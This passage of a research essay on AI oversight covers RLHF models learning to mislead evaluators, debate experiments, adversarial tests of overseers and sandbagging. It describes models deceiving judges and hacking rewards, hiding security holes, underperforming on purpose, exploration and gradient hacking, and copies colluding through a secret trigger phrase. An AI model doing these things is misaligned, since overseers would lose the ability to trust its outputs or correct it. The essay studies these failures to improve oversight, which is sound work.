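$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{1}{9999}\,e^{0.01t}.$$

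Half of the outputs are misleading when the odds reach 1, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 9999}{0.01} \approx 920 \text{ updates}.$$

The share is only about 1% after 460 updates and 10% after 700, but it is above 99% by 1,400.

It doesn't take a large flaw in the judge to produce a multiplier of this size. In a common idealisation of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies a strategy's probability by $e^{\eta R}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities still add up to one. Here $R$ is the strategy's average reward and $\eta$ is the step size. The odds of a dishonest strategy $d$ against honest play $h$ therefore change by a factor of

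$$e^{\eta\,(R(d)-R(h))}.$$

With a step size of 0.1, the misleading strategy needs an advantage of only 0.1 in average reward. If each strategy's reward is its chance of convincing the judge, 55% against 45% would be enough. A human tester who wins 55 debates out of 100 may well attribute the result to luck.

The same arithmetic can favor honesty. If honest play is ahead by 0.1, the odds of the misleading strategy halve about every 69 updates. So the argument shows that training can amplify a bias too small for a red team to notice, but not that training always ends in lies.

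The figure of 920 also depends heavily on the idealisation. A model has to produce a strategy before the judge can reward it, so the plainest form of gradient training reinforces a rare strategy very little. If each update adds $0.01\,p(1-p)$ to the log odds, instead of a full 0.01, the same change takes about a million updates. Practical training methods rescale their updates, so the number they need may fall somewhere between the two. On the other hand, real strategies overlap, and rewarding a slightly slanted answer raises the probability of answers that are more slanted. Training may therefore reach in stages a strategy that the model would almost never have produced directly.

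None of this requires the model to intend to deceive anyone, and the calculation is the same if the model is unaware that it has a judge. Human red-teamers, by contrast, form a theory of the judge and use it to choose what to try. Training can also reinforce accidental behaviors that nobody would have thought worth trying.

### Models that learned to win approval

Kenton and colleagues saw something like this with an AI judge, when reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect in human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a model on human approval.

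The researchers trained fairly small models, with about seven billion parameters, on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People were too expensive to use during training, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the stories, they tried one reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and another that learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people checking programs had mostly written a few simple tests.

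The researchers then showed real people the model's outputs for 250 questions from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to check each answer about a story, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run it.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
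|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setting, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong outputs were. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They weren't trying less hard, since on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

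The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators turned to testing them, and the programs tended to pass the tests people wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, yet people found it easier to recognize as wrong.

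Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on this model, although such a detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### What later work found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they reran the experiment to build on it, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, or fragments of text, although the stories averaged about 5,000, and that it gave the reward model none of the story. When they checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, it classified 86–88% of them as not containing enough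 information to answer the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the general-reward setting, one of the three. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the effect disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

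*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team defending its choices. They argued that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a person with no time to read it. However, their original paper hadn't mentioned either choice and had presented its training as standard practice.

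The critique seriously weakens the story results as evidence about ordinary training. In that setup, the model usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so the model could learn little except how to sound right. Under a protocol for superhuman AI, the judge couldn't check the answer either, but the model could often determine it. Whether the model would then give that answer depends on whether the truth scores better, which this experiment can't settle. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

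The programming result is more reliable. Its inputs were also cut short, but in only about a third of cases, and the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. It is still a fairly good example of training that made wrong work harder for people to catch.

The experiment supports the argument about search much more than the argument about strategies nobody could foresee. A human cheat would quickly think of inventing statistics, making tidy arguments and writing code that passes the obvious tests, so a competent red team could probably have found each of these strategies.

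### Training against an opponent

Nobody argued against Wen's models. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested what happens when a model faces an opponent. They trained a model with eight billion parameters to debate copies of itself about short stories hidden from the judge, as in Michael's 2023 experiment. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts.

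At each turn, the model being trained wrote two speeches. The researchers played both versions of the debate to the end and recorded the judge's confidence in the model's side. Training then made the model more likely to give the speech that had earned more confidence. The reward did not depend on the correct answer, so if the judge had a weakness that favoured lies, the model could learn to exploit it.

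By the end of training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% at the start. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the same period, a small increase but very unlikely to be due to chance. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model for consultancy. It persuaded the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The trained debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as it had before training. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers also tested both models with a different judge that they hadn't trained. Debaters that did well with one judge almost always did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), while for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that the consultant had partly learned what worked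 on one particular judge, as the argument about search would predict. When the model had an opponent, the same sort of search mostly found better evidence.

But the opponent didn't help in the way Irving and colleagues had hoped. When two consultants argued for opposite answers and the judge read both arguments together, accuracy was 75%, against 77% for a real debate. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, as after longer ones. So there was little sign that refutation mattered. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing evidence on both sides.

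This matters for the harder cases, where an honest debater has to expose a flaw that the judge would otherwise miss. The debaters were also much weaker models than their judge, and their only advantage was having read the text, as in the earlier experiments with stories. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might still discover confusing or obfuscated arguments. But their result shows that optimising against a judge doesn't always make the judge worse.

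### When there may be no second try

Engineers normally learn from failures. Yudkowsky's central claim in *AGI Ruin* is that they can't learn from one that kills everyone, so people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Any earlier test has to use a weaker system or safer conditions, and it won't show a problem that appears only when the system is powerful enough to do great harm.

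His main example is a system that deliberately changes its outward behaviour to look better aligned than it is. He suggests assuming that this problem appears about midway through the series of problems that emerge as systems get more capable. About half of the problems would then first appear after it, when good behaviour is no longer reliable evidence. Some might appear only when the system has a real chance to replace the people in charge of it. A laboratory simulation of that situation may not produce the same behaviour, because the system may be able to tell that the opportunity isn't real.

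Human red-teamers are poor stand-ins for a trained AI. They know they are in an experiment, they go home afterwards, and winning a debate gives them no power over anyone. Their failure may show that a judge is hard to mislead about a topic such as icebergs, but it can't show that a model that has argued honestly ten thousand times will keep doing so when it first stands to gain from dishonesty.

Part of this problem lies outside the oversight protocol, because a protocol could reward honesty in every debate and still produce a model that behaves differently after training. But the protocol also contributes to the problem, since a judge can't penalise behaviour that never comes up in training. If the model's worst options don't exist yet, a dishonest model that waits for them gets the same reward as an honest one.

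Yudkowsky says that people could deliberately cause problems early that would otherwise appear later, and learn from them. For this to be enough, they would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the lab, and find solutions that still work on the powerful AI itself. Having a human play a dishonest debater is a modest attempt to do this for one problem.

### Go and ciphers as precedents

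Sceptics can point to cases in which something withstood a great deal of human effort and then broke, and Go is a popular example. *AGI Ruin* opens its list with AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing itself. A later episode with another program is more relevant to red-teaming.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. The adversary eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo didn't detect until it was too late. KataGo had been public for about three years, and ordinary play hadn't exposed a weakness of this kind. The adversary wasn't good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. Later programs trained to resist the attack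 still lost to newly trained adversaries.

The episode is quite similar to training on a protocol. In both cases, an automatic search plays repeatedly against a mostly fixed target and keeps whatever works. The adversary also didn't need to be smarter than its target. The episode is therefore good evidence that a search can find flaws that years of ordinary use don't reveal.

The KataGo result is weaker evidence that a human red team would have missed the flaw. People who played KataGo were mostly trying to play well, which isn't how to beat it. Once the researchers had seen the winning strategy, they could explain it, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. So people had missed the strategy because nobody had been looking in the right place, not because it was beyond human understanding.

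Cryptography comes closer to a real red-team test. Designers publish their ciphers, and experts try for years to break them, with reputations to gain if they succeed. The record is mixed. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the knapsack problem in 1978, and Adi Shamir broke the basic version four years later. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, came from a 2011 proposal and had reached a late round of the US government's competition for new standards. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to break it in about an hour on a single processor core, with the help of a theorem that had been available since 1997. By contrast, the Advanced Encryption Standard has been public since 1998, and the best published attack on its full 128-bit version is only about four times faster than trying every key and would still take far longer than the age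 of the universe.

Cryptography once had something like a capability gap. IBM's designers knew by 1974 of a powerful technique, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret. Outside researchers didn't publish it until about 1990. For about fifteen years, their failure to break a cipher was weak evidence that a better-informed attacker would also fail. The technique broke ciphers designed without knowledge of it, such as FEAL, but IBM's own Data Encryption Standard resisted it fairly well because its designers had prepared for it.

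Long survival under expert attack can therefore be some evidence of safety, but oversight lacks several of the conditions that make it so. A cipher is an exact mathematical object that behaves the same way every time, while a human judge can get tired or change their mind. Anyone can check at once whether an attack on a cipher has worked. Cryptographers also attack weakened versions with fewer rounds of scrambling, which shows them how much margin the full version has left. A protocol with a human judge has none of these advantages. The cryptographers who broke SIKE were also much like those who had failed to, so a flaw can go unfound for eleven years even when the people who miss it are about as capable as those who eventually find it.

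### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that designers can limit what an adversary can do. Yudkowsky (2015) himself notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't reach out and upset the board. *Strong uncontainability* likewise grants that no amount of intelligence helps at tic-tac-toe, provided there is no real opponent to manipulate. Debate rules are meant to bring the game closer to these cases, for instance by limiting the length of arguments.

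Such limits still leave a vast number of possible messages. With an alphabet of only 30 symbols, there are about $10^{369}$ ways to fill the 250 characters that Barnes and colleagues allowed. If the limits work, they do so by removing whole families of tricks, such as overwhelming the judge with text. This is a real gain, and a human red team can check whether a particular family is gone. But the judge still has to read the message, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI much smarter than people could probably escape their control if they looked at its outputs at all. Tighter limits also restrict what the honest side can say, which makes the system less useful.

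Another reply, from Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who work on testing oversight against adversarial models, is that coming up with a deception is probably much easier than carrying it out. For instance, it takes little skill to imagine a program with a hidden security hole, but a lot to hide the hole from an expert reviewer. If so, people may be able to list the kinds of deception that a model somewhat smarter than they are could use. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect that people will eventually be unable to do this as models get further ahead.

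This reply is a stronger defense of the people who design the tests than of human adversaries. If execution is the hard part, a red team might think of the right attack, fail to carry it out, and report that the protocol held. The AI could then succeed with the same attack. The reply also assumes that somebody chooses the deception, but training can reinforce a deception that nobody had in mind.

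A third reply is that failures caught early can be corrected, so testers don't have to foresee everything. In the invented example, 1% of outputs are misleading after 460 updates, and it takes another 460 for the share to reach half. If experts check 300 random outputs at the 1% stage, there is a 95% chance that the sample contains at least one misleading output. The developer could then stop the training and repair the protocol, much as Kenton and colleagues did when their critics became too long-winded. This only works if the experts can recognise a misleading output, so a larger sample doesn't help with work that no person can check.

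Paul Christiano pressed a similar point against Yudkowsky in his 2022 post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can't learn anything useful from earlier experiments and failures, and he complained that Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. He also rejected the claim that people couldn't check an AI's important proposals, because in almost every field of research it is much easier to verify a result than to produce one. If he is right, judges can oversee an AI well beyond their own level, and a red team's findings stay relevant for longer. The physics debates are a difficult case for his view, because neither the judge nor the other expert could check an expert's argument.

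## The view that only the model itself can test its overseers

After a human red-team test, the developer still has to guess what a more capable AI would have done in the red team's place. In 2023, Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed that developers measure this. The developer takes the model it plans to train and use, and trains a copy to do something that the oversight process approves of but that other information shows to be bad. If the copy learns to do it, the process has a flaw that the model can exploit. If the developer tries hard and the copy still can't do it, that is evidence about the model itself, so the developer doesn't have to extrapolate from humans to AI.

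People still choose which failures to look for, set up the situations and find some way to tell good actions from bad ones. But they no longer have to supply the attacker's skill. Barnes had to advertise for people who could argue well for a false answer about physics, whereas here training produces a deceptive model.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt want to measure local adequacy. Oversight is locally adequate if it can recognise the actions that a particular model could take in a particular setting and knows to be harmful. This excludes honest mistakes, such as a bridge design with a flaw the model could not have known about. They would test each use of a model separately, since a programming assistant and a writing adviser can fail in different ways. In effect, they shrink the set $D$ of dishonest strategies to what one model can do in one job, and then let the model search it.

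They mean to test the whole procedure, including the people in it and any AI help those people get, rather than a reward model that stands in for those people during training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a reward model if it trains directly on that model's scores. Shlegeris and Greenblatt don't think this is a serious problem, because they expect developers to keep retraining the reward model on fresh verdicts, which should stop the system from exploiting any flaw very far. That seems right if people can recognise a trick once it turns up in a sample, but if they can't, the fresh verdicts will contain the same mistake. If a developer trains against a fixed judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, nothing corrects the judge's flaws during training.

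### How the testers know that an action was bad

The test needs what researchers call ground truth, a better source of information than the overseer. Such a source may not exist for the work a developer cares about most. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe several ways to get one or do without it.

The simplest method is to check answers more carefully than would be practical during training. If reviewers normally spend ten minutes on an answer, experts could spend a week on each answer in a small sample. This only catches failures that a careful person can see, given enough time.

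Another way is to replace the dangerous failure with a proxy failure that is harmless, easy to check, and about as hard to achieve. Suppose a model writes software for the datacentre where it runs, and the developer worries that it could hide a security hole in the code and take control of a server. The testers can train a copy of the model to write code that gets past the reviewers and deletes one particular file on a server the copy has no permission to use. The hard part of both tasks is gaining the ability to run commands on the server unnoticed. A model doing real damage would then do something subtle, but the testers can easily check whether the copy has deleted the file.

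A proxy failure is a fair stand-in if the model could get away with it exactly when it could get away with the real failure. If the proxy is easier to get away with, the developer may waste effort on a problem it doesn't have. It's a much worse mistake to choose a proxy that is harder to get away with, because the oversight can then pass the test and still miss the real failure. The designers therefore need a fairly good idea of how the model might deceive them. For this, Shlegeris and Greenblatt rely on their view that deceptions are easier to think of than to execute. They expect proxies to work best for flagrantly bad actions. They're less confident about answers that are merely less helpful than they could have been, because it's hard to find a proxy like the deleted file for those.

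Testers can also move to a field where they know more than the judge. Suppose mathematicians in a new subfield want research advice from a model, and can't tell whether it is deliberately giving them bad advice. The testers could pick number theory, find mathematicians who know about as much number theory as the real overseers know about the new subfield, and train a copy of the model to give advice that these mathematicians like but number theorists consider bad. Forecasting allows a similar test, in which the judge sees only what people knew before a past date and the testers know what happened next.

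The last method needs no ground truth. The testers train two copies of the model to give contradictory answers that both satisfy the overseer. If they succeed, at least one of the approved answers must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Failure is less informative, because the overseer might have a bias that pushes every model towards the same wrong answer. Shlegeris and Greenblatt therefore want this method used only alongside tests that use ground truth.

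Using proxy failures and substitute fields still requires some extrapolation, since someone has to judge how closely number theory resembles the new subfield. Shlegeris and Greenblatt accept extrapolating between tasks for the same model, but they don't want to rely on extrapolating from weak models to strong ones.

### The worst model that passes

Where the testers can score the truth, they can train copies of the model on the reward

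$$R = \alpha R_{\text{oversight}} - (1-\alpha) R_{\text{true}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{oversight}}$ is the score from the oversight process, $R_{\text{true}}$ is the score from experts or another better source, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the copy is trained only to maximize the overseer's score, as in normal training. As the testers lower $\alpha$, training rewards worse work more strongly, even when that work lowers the overseer's score. Plotting the two scores for each value of $\alpha$ gives a trade-off curve, which shows how bad the work can get before the overseer's score drops noticeably.

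Suppose normal training scores about 0.80 with the overseer, and the score varies enough between runs that anything above 0.77 would look normal. The table gives invented results for two protocols.

| $\alpha$ | Protocol A: overseer's score | Protocol A: true score | Protocol B: overseer's score | Protocol B: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.75 | 0.800 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.790 | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0.75 |
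| 0.8 | 0.775 | 0.50 | 0.795 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.720 | 0.35 | 0.760 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.05 | 0.600 | 0.42 |

Under protocol A, the copy trained at $\alpha = 0.8$ passes with an overseer's score of 0.775, although its true score is only 0.50. The copy trained at 0.7 has an even lower true score, but its overseer's score of 0.72 is too low to pass. The result for protocol A is therefore 0.50, the lowest true score among the models that pass. The result for protocol B is 0.72. Testers who tried more values of $\alpha$ might find a slightly lower result for either protocol.

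Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggest one way of setting the pass mark. The bad model's average reward should beat the tenth percentile of rewards from normal training, and none of its actions should score much lower than anything normal training produces. Without the second requirement, a model could do something outrageous once, get caught, and make up the lost reward elsewhere.

The true score is an average, however. On a scale from 0 to 1, one disastrous action in every thousand lowers a model's average by at most 0.001, which nobody would notice on the curve. If the worry is a rare catastrophe, a better test is whether the copy can get a proxy failure past the overseer even once.

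Sandwiching wouldn't distinguish the two protocols in the table, because it scores only the normally trained model, and at $\alpha = 1$ both protocols get 0.75. But protocol A has a lot of slack, meaning very different models can earn nearly the same reward. A misaligned model could use the slack to give good answers where it knows the developers can check and worse answers elsewhere. Training the copy to be bad removes this option. Proxy failures are also useless in a sandwiching experiment, because a normally trained model has no reason to delete the chosen file.

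Sandwiching tests the normally trained model, so it can detect improvements that an adversarial test would miss. For example, some changes to training might make a model more honest without making its overseer harder to fool. A protocol that does badly in the adversarial test may also still produce a good model, if training never finds the bad strategies that the overseer would have accepted. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would run both tests, while keeping in mind that a model might sabotage the sandwiching experiment.

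### Overseers with known flaws

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tested the idea on a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones, and gives a clue. A fixed program then guesses the words most similar to the clue, and stops when it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed.

The overseers were also programs, so the researchers could choose their flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, and so overrated some risky clues. A biased overseer took account of all four but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. The researchers compare negligence to missing a clause in a draft law, and bias to being attached to particular details of the draft.

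In the basic protocol, the overseer scores the clue by itself. In consultancy (a term the debate studies use slightly differently), the model lists the good words it is aiming at and the overseer decides whether the program will guess them all. The third protocol adds a critic, a second model that points to bad words likely to come up before the good ones. The overseer only has to check the critic's claims, so negligence stops mattering. Neither consultancy nor the critic corrects for bias.

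The researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, both normally and with an added incentive to score well with the flawed overseer and badly with a faultless one. Such an incentive can weaken training even when the overseer has no flaws. In that case, Shlegeris and Greenblatt's two rewards are equal and their formula becomes $R = (2\alpha - 1)R_{\text{true}}$, so at $\alpha = 0.6$ the model would have only a fifth of the usual incentive to do well. The Codenames researchers found that an early version of their incentive also made training worse in this case, so they switched to one that leaves the reward unchanged whenever the two overseers agree.

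They also tried a simple search with no training, which sampled eight possible clues and kept the one with the highest reward. The table shows the true scores, averaged over 4,096 games for the trained models.

| Protocol | Overseer's flaw | Normal training | Training with incentive | Search with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.09 |
| Basic | Negligence | 2.78 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
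| Basic | Bias | 2.69 | 1.46 | 1.16 |
| Consultancy | Negligence | 2.70 | 2.35 | 1.09 |
| Consultancy | Bias | 2.76 | 2.38 | 1.13 |
| Critic | Negligence | 2.95 | 2.87 | 3.07 |
| Critic | Bias | 2.60 | 2.40 | 1.16 |

The incentive exposed weaknesses that normal training had mostly left hidden. Under the basic protocol with a negligent overseer, the true score fell from 2.78 to 1.73, while the overseer's own estimate hardly changed, from 4.22 to 4.00. With the critic, negligence did very little damage, as the researchers had predicted from the design.

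The last column fits this view less well. Judging by the trained models, consultancy and the critic seem to protect a biased overseer fairly well, since the true score stays around 2.4. But the search got it down to about 1.15, almost as low as under the basic protocol, so the trained models had mostly failed to exploit a flaw that was already there. The researchers suspect that the search took advantage of noise in the guessing program, and they say longer training might have had a larger effect. Either way, the worst model a red team finds gives only a lower limit on how badly the overseer can go wrong.

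Research on image classifiers has run into the same problem. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that when an attack fails, either the classifier is robust or the attack is weak. It proposes first testing the attack on a problem that is known to have a solution. Testers of oversight could similarly give the overseer a deliberate blind spot and check whether their training method finds it. If the method misses the planted flaw, its failure to find others is very weak evidence that there are none.

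Codenames is very different from research advice or datacentre code, and no human overseer is negligent in such a regular way. In *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, which is closer to real use, Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2026) found that a strong model could write poor research proposals that a weaker AI scorer rated highly, and that a better-designed scorer could largely resist this.

### A model that holds back

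The main objection is that a misaligned model, if it understands the purpose of the test, could avoid attacking the overseer's flaws during the test and exploit them later. This sandbagging would be particularly harmful here because the developer would take the failed attack as a reason for trust.

A model could sandbag even though the test rewards it for deceiving the overseer, because training can't reinforce a deception that the model never tries. Researchers call this exploration hacking. A more exotic possibility is gradient hacking, in which a model influences how training changes it. When Shlegeris and Greenblatt wrote, nobody had observed either one.

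They took the objection seriously but doubted that it would defeat the whole approach. They would limit exploration hacking by mixing the reward training with training in which the model imitates people working with AI help. The model would then have to be very sure which kind of training it was in before it held back. They would guard against gradient hacking by watching for easier abilities that a model would presumably need first, such as predicting how training on a given example would change its own internals. They also thought that models would probably become dangerous and useful before they could resist training in ways that nobody could fix.

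Shlegeris and Greenblatt's test has an advantage over ordinary ones because it doesn't have to look like real use. In an ordinary test, a model that recognises it is being tested can behave well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes such recognition as a growing problem, according to a summary on the Japanese edition of HeadTopics. Shlegeris and Greenblatt don't mind if the model knows it is in a test, since they reward it for misbehaving and want to see how well it can.

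They concede one kind of case, in which the reward is extremely sparse. Suppose copies of a model share a secret phrase that tells them when to turn against people. Training can't reward the model for revealing the phrase until the model has said it. If the phrase has 20 characters from an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ possibilities, so the model won't say it by accident. Most deceptions are different because training can reach them in stages, starting from slightly slanted answers.

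Later evidence on sandbagging is mixed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest for the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, training some of them to underperform on certain tests, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified one of the five correctly. When it was then allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance. Sandbagging was easier to undo than to detect. A little training on correct answers to the test in question restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

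For a test of oversight, restoring a model's full performance matters more than identifying which models were underperforming on purpose, because the developer wants to know what the model can do. The result on restoring performance is encouraging, but Taylor and colleagues had correct answers to train on, and training on other tasks didn't work. Someone testing an overseer would need examples of successful deceptions, which are what the test is supposed to find. Taylor and colleagues also warn that underperformance that a red team trained into a model may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals. They used ten models across a practice round and the final contest, with a single team of detectives, and don't estimate how often either method would work.

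### When the judge gets help from the same model

So far the overseer has been separate from the model, but in debate and similar protocols, the judge often gets help from copies of the model in training. These copies might work together to make bad actions look good.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt would test the whole system at once. The red team would have to produce a set of models, one for each role, that all earn about as much reward as normally trained ones and still get a proxy failure past the judge. Shlegeris and Greenblatt tried to make this precise by requiring the set to be close to an equilibrium, where no participant can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

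Debate shows why this is a natural rule. Suppose a liar makes a false argument, and the opponent knows the flaw but keeps quiet and scores 0.2. If the opponent could score 0.6 by speaking up, the pair is far from an equilibrium, and continued training would probably end the silence. If the argument is instead obfuscated and the opponent can't find the flaw, its best reply might score only 0.21, so the pair is close to an equilibrium even though the judge is wrong. The rule would exclude the first case as unrealistic and count the second as a real break.

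The researchers couldn't get the definition right. Every formal version they tried had a counterexample, although the counterexamples seemed unrealistic to them. One difficulty is that the roles may share the same network, so changing one changes the others. Another is that if the testers train one participant while freezing the rest, that participant will probably learn bizarre outputs that fool the others, which suggests that the system was never in equilibrium. The researchers had only spent a couple of days on the problem, and thought that common sense might be enough to decide whether a red team had found a real problem.

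Common sense may be enough when the red team finds an obvious break. It's less satisfactory when the team finds nothing, because somebody still has to say which sets of models it should have looked for. Sandbagging is also harder to deal with here. By their own account, training can't bring out something like a secret phrase that prompts a copy on the judge's side to approve bad work, and a test of the complete system could miss it.

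### The test has to wait for the model

People can attack a protocol years before anyone builds the AI it is meant for, which is partly why the approach appealed to Irving and Askell. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt's test can't begin until the model exists. By then the developer has spent most of the money, and a bad result would come when there is strong pressure to go ahead anyway.

If a developer runs the test before training the model on the protocol, the result might no longer hold halfway through, because training may also make the model more capable. The HeadTopics summary reports a related warning from OpenAI that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next. The developer could repeat the test at intervals, which would fit the proposal in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) to require structured safety documentation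 before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But each repetition is itself a training run, and if it lasts only a few days while the real run lasts for months, the model has far more opportunity to find a flaw during the real run.

The test itself is somewhat risky because it involves training a powerful model to deceive people. Harmless proxies reduce the risk, but they don't make the model less skilled at deception, so the developer has to keep the copy well contained and delete it afterwards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how the company strengthened its own containment.

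Shlegeris and Greenblatt saw the wait as less of a drawback. They expected safety research to look very different once dangerous models exist, because researchers will be able to measure each protocol on the model itself, fix it, and measure again. They wanted researchers to practise now on weaker models, so that the method is ready in time. Shlegeris later regretted that few people had done so. A developer choosing a protocol for a model that is two years from completion can still test it only with people and weaker models.

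## The view that tests must support a wider argument

A developer who has to choose a protocol before the model exists can still reason about what the model could do. A protocol is safe only if it works against every dishonest strategy the model could use, and a test samples only some of them. A mathematical proof could cover them all, including ones nobody has thought of. People who take this view want confidence in a protocol to come from a proof, or from a structured argument built around one, with human tests supporting the parts of the argument that concern people.

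Geoffrey Irving has worked on both approaches. He co-wrote the original paper on debate and the proposal to try it with human debaters, and later helped the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, write out the wider argument.

### What perfect debaters could settle

The judge in the complexity analogy is limited to polynomial time, so the number of steps can grow like a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, but cannot double with every extra symbol. The problems the judge can solve alone form the class P. If an untrusted adviser provides solutions to check, such as a filled-in sudoku, the judge can solve the problems in NP. But the adviser has no equally simple way to show that a puzzle has no solution.

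An opponent helps much more. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 40 moves of some board game, counting both players' moves, with about 30 legal moves at each turn. The game can go in about $30^{40}$ ways, or roughly $10^{59}$, which is too many for the judge to check. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing once, because White will win if a win can be forced, and otherwise Black will find a defence. The judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see who won.

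PSPACE is the set of problems that one can restate as a game of this kind with a manageable number of moves. A computer could solve these problems without an opponent by working through the possible games one at a time and reusing the same memory.

A map-colouring problem shows how cross-examination extends the range to NEXP. A short program can describe a map of $2^{300}$ countries by reporting whether a given pair shares a border. The problem is to decide whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. A complete colouring would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

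Alice claims that a colouring exists. In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask her for one country's colour and then its neighbour's, and she could choose the second answer to fit the first. With cross-examination, he asks two copies of Alice, and each copy hears about only one country. Neither can adjust its answer to the other's, so Alice has in effect committed herself to a complete colouring. If it contains a mistake, a perfect Bob will name two neighbours with the same colour, and the judge only has to compare two answers.

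### What trainable debaters lose

The debaters in these examples have to search through an astronomical number of possibilities, which no real AI can do. Suppose instead that Alice is a program that training could produce, and that she is small enough to store and fast enough to run. If this program can convince a careful examiner, someone could give the judge the program itself. The judge could then run it, ask it random questions and check the answers.

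Problems that a judge can settle in this way belong to a class called MA, named after Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it using random choices and must be right with high probability. Here the program is the proof. MA contains NP, and many theorists suspect that the two are the same. Adding a second program that attacks the first may let the judge settle somewhat more problems, but theorists expect even this to cover far fewer problems than PSPACE. Debate would still be useful, because training would do the hard searching and the judge would only have to check the result.

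Limited debaters also face the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the honest side may have to do far more work than the liar. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras found protocols, which they called doubly-efficient debate, that let an honest debater win with a manageable amount of work, even against a liar with vastly more computing power. But the honest debater must be able to carry out every step of a procedure for reaching the answer, and an expert who only senses that an argument takes the wrong approach can't do that.

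### Prover-estimator debate

The same three researchers published prover-estimator debate in 2025 to cover cases where the honest side can't carry out the whole procedure. In outline, it works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims.
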